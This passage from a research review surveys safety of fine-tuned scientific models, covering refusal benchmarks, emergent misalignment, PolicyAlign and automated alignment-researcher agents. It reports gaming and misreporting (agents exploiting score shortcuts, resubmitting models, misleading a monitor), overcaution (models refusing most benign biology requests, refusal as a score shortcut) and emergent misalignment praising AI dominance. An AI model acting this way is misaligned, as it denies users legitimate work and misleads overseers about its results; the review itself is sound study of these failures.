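| Intern-S1-Pro | Science | 68.0% | 10.8% | 2.76 |
| S1-VL-32B | Science | 44.6% | 3.3% | 2.68 |
| InternAgent | Science | 8.3% | 0% | 2.22 |
| o3 | General | 82.2% | 16.8% | 3.37 |
| o3 Deep Research | Research agent | 45.0% | 0% | 2.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.95 |
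| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 58.0% | 22.8% | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.78 |

Intern-S1-Pro, the successor to one of SoSBench's six specialised models, refused more harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Specialisation therefore does not inevitably lead to poor safety, although Shanghai AI Laboratory developed both Intern-S1-Pro and the test used for this comparison. InternAgent refused almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that agents that search and plan were generally riskier than language models alone, and o3's refusals nearly halved when it ran as a research agent.

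GPT-5.4 seldom refused, but its answers were the least harmful in the table, presumably because they stayed general or left out critical steps. The models answered different sets of requests, so the last column is not a strict comparison, but it shows that a refusal rate alone can be misleading.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

SoSBench attributes the idea that fine-tuning erodes safety to a 2023 experiment. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two models that reliably refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data that was not meant to make them less safe. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and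 from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B Chat.

They suggested that the models partly forgot their safety training, and that examples of always helping the user conflict with it. High learning rates and small batches made the loss of safety worse. Mixing refusals into the training data reduced this loss but did not restore the original level of safety.

A follow-up from 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave a more specific explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. If a model begins with an apology, a refusal follows almost automatically, but little in its training stops it from continuing once it has begun with "Sure". Ordinary fine-tuning changes the probabilities of those opening words most, and limiting how much they could change preserved more of the refusals.

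Scientific fine-tuning fits this account well. A chemistry data set may contain hundreds of thousands of questions, each followed directly by an answer, and a dangerous question can look like the rest. However, the models in these experiments are old and the size of the effect depends on the training settings, so a developer can't use the 2023 figures to predict the damage to a new model.

### Emergent misalignment

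A model that has lost its refusals is willing to do what a harmful user asks. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody asks it to, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the original model gave no misaligned answers, while about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some praised AI dominating people, and others gave dangerous advice.

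In two control experiments, training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intent behind the flawed code, not on the flaws alone. The misaligned model still refused many harmful requests that a model fine-tuned to comply with them would accept, so emergent misalignment is a different failure from the loss of refusals.

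In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports without precautions. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. An open model fine-tuned on flawed code had given misaligned answers only about 6% of the time, and many of its other answers were incoherent. Emergent misalignment appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

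OpenAI researchers repeated the test by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The resulting models became misaligned, while models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces the misalignment to patterns in the model's internal activity that were also active when it processed text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening the main pattern in a normal model made it misaligned, and suppressing it in a misaligned model improved its behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that the model has learned many kinds of character from human text, and that shifting towards a bad one is an easier way to fit the wrong advice than learning a separate falsehood for each question. Consistent with these results, Turner and Soligo's group found that removing a single direction of activity,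 identified in one fine-tuned open model, reduced misalignment in others trained on different data.

A few hundred good examples were enough to largely restore GPT-4o's behaviour, even when they came from a different subject.

Automated methods can unintentionally train a medical model to give bad advice. A teacher model may produce wrong answers that sound confident, and an answer with a dangerous dose may score highly on a rubric. The experiments used data in which most or all of the advice was bad, so they do not show that occasional accidental errors would have the same effect. They are still a reason to test fine-tuned medical models on questions unrelated to medicine.

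### Uneven safety across kinds of harm

A single safety score can hide large differences in how often a model helps with different kinds of wrongdoing. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, asked five open models to help with seven kinds, using 20 scenarios for each. Gemma 3 27B complied with 8% of requests about human trafficking and 93% of those about designing surveillance. Across all five models, compliance averaged 14.7% for trafficking, 69.7% for scientific fraud and 85.7% for surveillance.

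When Bugaud asked the models to analyse a surveillance scheme rather than design it, they usually identified the harm. They tended to refuse requests that described a recognised crime in plain terms and to accept those phrased as engineering or management problems. Bugaud noticed afterwards that compliance was lowest where the United States has specific criminal laws and agencies to enforce them, but seven kinds of harm are too few to establish a cause.

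Gemma 3 27B was also the main grader, so it graded its own answers. A second model agreed with 95% of its compliance verdicts in a sample of 140, but no person checked either model's verdicts. Five commercial models were accessed through a coding product with its own filters. They complied far less often, from 0.2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Scientific fraud was still their weakest area on average. GPT-5.2 helped with 40% of the fraud requests, though many of its results were missing.

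### PolicyAlign: training from a written policy

If safety training does not carry over from one field to another, each field may need its own. Collecting examples of good refusals from doctors or toxicologists would take a long time. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train directly from a written policy instead, an idea related to Constitutional AI's list of principles. The process has three steps:

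1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The model in training answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. Requests on which the policy makes the most difference are kept.
3. The model without the policy learns to behave like a copy that can see it.

The second step ranks each request x by

s(x) = ℓ(ordinary answer) − ℓ(policy-guided answer)

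where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model, without the policy, assigns to an answer. Suppose it gives its ordinary answer −0.5 per token and the policy-guided one −2.0. The score is 1.5, so the policy would change its behaviour a great deal and the request is worth training on. If the figures were −0.5 and −0.7, the model would already behave much as the policy requires.

In the third step, the model writes its own answer y, and training minimises

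L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y so far) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, policy, y so far) )

with the sum taken over the tokens in the answer. This form of KL divergence heavily penalises words that the model considers likely and the teacher does not. If the model gives a 30% probability to opening with "Sure" and the teacher gives it 1%, that word contributes 0.3 × log(0.3/0.01), or about 1.0. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the model itself, so no stronger model has to supply the answers.

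Wu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with policies based on the professional codes of financial analysts and of American doctors and lawyers. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to dangerous requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Field | Harmfulness, before and after | Test of ability, before and after | Legitimate requests answered, before and after |
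|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.75 → 1.10 | 58.9% → 57.3% | n/a |
| Law | 3.94 → 2.08 | n/a → 42.0% | n/a → 98.5% |
| Finance | 4.29 → 2.21 | 42.0% → 42.0% | 99.9% → 99.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on safe example answers did more damage than PolicyAlign. It lowered the medical score to 46.0%, and the model then answered only 85.6% of the legitimate financial requests. One likely reason is that PolicyAlign trains the model on its own answers, which changes it less than training it on text from another source.

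Needless refusal still increased on XSTest, a harder test that includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. With a general safety policy, full compliance fell from 94.4% to 88.8%, so the share of questions not fully answered doubled. Putting the policy in the prompt alone gave 85.2%, and supervised fine-tuning gave 81.6%.

PolicyAlign has not yet solved the problem that SoSBench raised. Wu and colleagues did not apply it to a specialised scientific model, and they tested only single-turn conversations. Their general safety policy covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they report no separate results for such requests. The teacher is also the same model as the student, except that it is given the policy document. A code of medical ethics may remind it not to help a patient obtain drugs illegally, but doesn't list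 which harmless-sounding compounds are ingredients of poisons. To recognise such a compound, the model would have to know the technical facts already or find them in the policy.

Another option is to remove the dangerous knowledge, which SoSBench tests on a small scale. Jiang and colleagues used a version of the open model Mixtral that its developers had modified to unlearn hazardous material. The share of harmful responses fell from 79% to 57% in biology but hardly changed or rose slightly in the other subjects, and accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped by about one point.

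### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Safety training that makes a model refuse more often will also make it refuse scientists' requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology requests. The requests in each set share the same task and differ only in risk, from benign through borderline to dual-use. When 19 models were given the same requests, their overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

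The project's online table, *RefusalBench*, breaks these figures down. Every model below also refused at least 95% of a separate set of clearly dangerous requests.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% |

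A simple measure of discrimination is the refusal rate for clearly dangerous requests minus the rate for benign ones. Grok 4.20 scores 0.97 out of 1 and Kimi K2.6 only 0.09, although both refuse nearly everything in the dangerous set. A model can therefore block obvious threats without refusing much benign work. Dual-use requests are harder to judge. Gemini answered most of them and Claude answered none, and which of them was right depends on who was asking and what they could already find elsewhere.

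SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists clinicians, students and educators among those affected by broad refusal. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes a bioengineer who describes "my daily experience" with frontier models as "one of frustration". Refusals can also distort comparisons between models, as in the OwkinZero tests. These harms are frequent but mostly small, while a model's help with a biological weapon would be very rare but possibly catastrophic, so reducing needless refusals can't be the only goal.

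That argument is strongest for the few requests that could contribute to mass harm. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a question about detecting a toxin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 75% of SciHazard's legitimate requests but only 55% of its harmful ones. A scientist who meets such refusals every day may well switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which also reduces the safety benefit. For less severe requests, a cautious answer that omits the critical steps may be better for both research and safety than a refusal.

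Developers of specialised models could test them with matched sets of dangerous and legitimate requests before and after each stage of training. A drop in refusals of dangerous requests after continued pretraining would suggest that it had weakened earlier safety training, while a low refusal rate from the start would suggest that the model had received too little. After any further safety training, the legitimate requests would show whether the model had learned to recognise danger or only to refuse requests that use the vocabulary of its field.

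## Automated alignment researchers: AI agents that develop training methods

In all the cases so far, people designed the training method, and a model, program or experiment supplied the signal. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that takes over much of the design work. It reads earlier research, proposes a training method, writes the code, trains a model, checks the score and tries again. The score guides the agent much as a reward guides a model in training, and a badly chosen one can mislead either.

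Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026. The April study was about judging chat answers accurately, which is alignment in the broad sense. The August study was about safety and honesty, which is alignment in the narrow sense.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a weak-to-strong problem. The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had to learn which of two chat answers people prefer, using only labels from an older Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Burns and colleagues had got their weakest results on this kind of task. The measure was performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap between the teacher and a fully trained student that weak supervision closes.

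Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each of the nine agents had its own workspace, and they all shared a forum and a store of code. A remote server held the correct labels and scored the agents' predictions. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could choose methods by their test scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set, and the 0.97 is probably somewhat higher than the same method would score on fresh questions.

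### What the agents tried

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to weak labels that agree with a true–false pattern in the student's internal activity, then adjust the student until swapping the two answers no longer changes its verdict | 0.93 |
| Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and train on corrected labels | 0.78 |
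| Train on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own sense of which examples are alike | 0.75 |
| Train on the teacher's most confident labels, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Soften the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

Most of these methods use what the student already knows to find the teacher's mistakes. The label-correcting method does this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 70% chance of being the better one, but the teacher prefers B, and the teacher is right about 60% of the time on similar examples. The corrected probability for A is

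(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The student therefore trains on a weak preference for A, against the teacher's label. The method then uses the improved student to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and repeats the process once more.

### Why varied starting points helped

Each agent began with a different but vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents received no suggestions and soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. Agents that all pursue one idea largely duplicate each other's experiments and have little new to share on the forum. The second team progressed more slowly, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it still reached almost three times the human baseline.

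More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first running a small test of the underlying assumption. A long list of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, also slowed them down because many sounded good but did not work. Wen and colleagues made these observations in development runs and did not confirm them at full scale.

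### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on new tasks, in which the student judged solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much less accurate on code.

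A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, raised the score on a helpfulness test by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this failure its headline. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the most effective method, but the full study identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore does not show whether the best method would have worked on Sonnet 4.

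The label-correcting method needs a student with fairly clear preferences before training. Sonnet 4's base model had only faint preferences when it had to answer with a single letter. Wen and colleagues suspect that letting the model reason first would have helped, but they did not test this. They also warn that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

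### Shortcuts to a higher score

Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Majority voting is a legitimate training signal elsewhere (see the section on DeepSeek-R1), but here it bypassed the weak supervision that the study was meant to test. Other agents ran the programs that the student had to judge, or inferred hidden labels from small changes in the score.

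Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the separate test of unfamiliar problems, so such a test can miss a shortcut. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

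### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, expanded the work from one problem to ten. For each alignment failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard.

An agent had to describe each method in a short paper before it saw any results. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark questions. It also rejected methods that used training text from the agent or any larger model, so that agents could not teach the small model to copy Claude. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

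A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose training raises three benchmark scores from 0.50 to 0.90, from 0.60 to 0.80 and from 0.40 to 0.46. This closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gaps to 1.0, so the overall score is the geometric mean, (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 34%. An ordinary average would give 47%. Doubling the weakest result to 20% would lift the overall score to 43%, but raising the strongest to 90% would lift it only to 36%. A method that fails to improve even one of the benchmarks gets an overall score of zero.

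The table shows the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
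| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
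| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The percentages come from different models and benchmarks, so they do not show that reward hacking is easier to fix than sycophancy. Each is also the best result from many attempts, usually 150 or more, so luck will have improved some of them.

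### Hidden tests and larger models

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested the same kind of misbehaviour with different material. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the ones they chose.

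They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods improved the ratings for almost every failure. The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model.

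A higher leaderboard score did not always mean a safer model. In the Petri audit, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5 on deception, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winners therefore did little or no better in the audit than the mid-ranked methods. This resembles the flattening that Gao and colleagues measured when they optimised against a reward model, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures. They suggest that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

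Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents optimised a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third, although it did well on a fourth. Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no improvement on average on benchmarks the agents had not seen.

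### A loose check on ability

A method was disqualified if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, ability to do school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The mathematics score fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking.

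Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's summary therefore overstates the result when it says that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says that the fixes "largely" preserved capability.

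### The methods behind the gains

The agents mostly refined published techniques. The winning method against deception recorded the small model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt added pressure, such as an offer of money for saying what the user wanted to hear. On its own, this could teach the model to contradict or ignore anything added to a question, so the agent included pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, and trained the model to correct only the false one.

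About three quarters of the methods used answers that the target model had written. For most failures, the amount of training data had little relation to the score, and the typical method for social bias used only about 300 examples.

The choice of training objective mattered more, at least for sycophancy. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed no more than 6% of the gap, even when they could write any training data. Their best result rose to 19% when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26% with no restrictions. The best unrestricted method shifted the copy's internal activity away from sycophancy before training the model to match it. Each figure comes from a single run.

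Agents do not always try methods other than supervised fine-tuning. *AutoSFT* (2026) cites an audit from the PostTrainBench benchmark, in which agents with control of the whole training process settled on supervised fine-tuning and spent most of their remaining effort revising the data. In the August study, 56% of the 1,601 methods were mainly supervised fine-tuning and only two used reinforcement learning, which is hard to fit into 30 minutes.

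### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

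The human experts could not test their ideas, see scores or make revisions, while the agents tried well over 100 methods for most failures. A human idea that failed the ability check scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that agents who can experiment do better than experts who cannot, and the same would probably be true if both groups were people.

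The choice of average also affects how large the difference looks. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for human ideas, but the agents' average includes only the best method from each of several runs, while the human average includes every idea. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and that both used the same core idea of training the model to keep to its own honest answers.

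The agents compare better on cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the cost of graphics processors.

Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each began with a human idea and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. They also gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. These agents explored more widely at first, but they converged within about 20 methods and did no better in the end.

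This appears to conflict with the April finding that varied starting points help. The August jailbreak comparison used seven teams for each condition, while the April comparison used one, so the August result is less likely to be due to luck. But the tasks and models differed, and the August agents all began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given the unguided teams enough variety. For a new problem with little published work, varied starting points may still be worth the small effort.

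### Cheating and its detection

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden step. None of the reported methods came from these runs.

The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the two may share blind spots. It also relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, in which they often stated their intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

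### An early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a model could help align a slightly stronger successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial safety-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment process. The agent had to reduce all ten failures together and could change only the training data.

In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 data sets. Training on the best one, which contained around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than that of the April trial on Sonnet 4.

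However, Petri produced both the score that the agent optimised and the score used in the final comparison. Anthropic's summary describes the agent's data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the production process, but the two processes did different jobs, since Anthropic's full training has to cover far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to alignment overall, and they did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

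### Refusal as a shortcut

Two longer experiments show how easily such a search can produce an unhelpful model. For a week, 12 agents worked on GLM-4-32B and another 12 on Qwen2.5-72B, again using Petri to score the results. The ten kinds of harm differed somewhat from the earlier ones and included self-harm and harassment. A geometric mean would have been zero whenever one of the ten failed to improve, so Chen and colleagues took the mean over the improved kinds and multiplied it by the share that improved. For example, a method that improved five of the ten by 40% each would score 20%.

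The best acceptable methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. One rejected method reached 48.0% on the smaller model, but it made the model refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed for this reason. Chen and colleagues had added a check for needless refusal in advance. Without it, the search would have picked a model that looked much safer mainly because it helped less.

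### Research that no benchmark can score

The main published criticism is about what happens when agents move on to harder questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Raising a PGR score is a crisp task. People often judge fuzzy questions badly, such as whether a collection of experiments shows that a new model is safe to release.

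Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that people do not expect, and produce too much work for anyone to check closely. Ten papers by the same model may share a mistaken assumption, which makes them weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

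In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but if a dangerous AI system is mistakenly judged safe, it could be released before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both of which they consider unsolved: training agents on checkable tasks in the hope that their skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check, and breaking hard judgements into easier ones. Debate, for example, has no good way to combine many uncertain findings that depend on each other.

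Chen and colleagues answer part of this criticism by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) also supports starting with research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating this kind of research, and hopes that large amounts of it will help people automate the rest safely. But somebody still has to choose the benchmarks and decide what a high score means for a model in use. Chen and colleagues also point out that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark.

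Wen and Kirchner worked on both studies, which came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The teams published their code, so other groups can check the results. An independent repeat of the August study with stricter ability tests would be especially useful.

### What a test on a scientific model would need

The August study used general-purpose models, but its method could in principle be applied to the safety gaps that SoSBench found in scientific models. Chen and colleagues accept a target model only if its starting score on every benchmark is between 0.05 and 0.9. All six specialised models would meet this condition on SoSBench.

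SoSBench alone would not be enough, because methods that improve scores on one benchmark often fail on others. The agents would need several sets of dangerous requests from different sources, with another set kept hidden from them. They would also need matched legitimate requests, because otherwise the quickest way to a high score would be to refuse everything.

The ability check would have to cover the model's own field, because a school mathematics test would not show that a chemistry model had become worse at predicting reactions. An instruction-following test would be of little use for ether0, which had already lost most of its ability to follow instructions.

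Finding safe answers to train on is a harder problem. The agents usually train the target model on its own answers, which works for deception because the model answers truthfully when it is not under pressure. But a chemistry model that does not recognise a dangerous compound cannot write the right refusal, a limitation PolicyAlign shares. The rules would have to allow data from experts or a stronger model, which the August study mostly prohibited.

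Agents built on a model like Claude Opus 4.7 might also refuse to handle dangerous biology requests, even to make another model safer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless biology requests in RefusalBench. A laboratory would probably need special access to a less restricted model and tighter security around the experiment.

Agents that try to improve a scientific model's accuracy need fast scores, but a new laboratory experiment can take weeks. They could instead use existing measurements, as PertMind did, or a model that predicts the experiment's result. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach for AI research, training agents on predicted outcomes so that they need fewer real experiments. In biology, this would lead to a version of rbio1's problem, since an agent that trusts a faulty predictor would design training methods around the predictor's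 mistakes.
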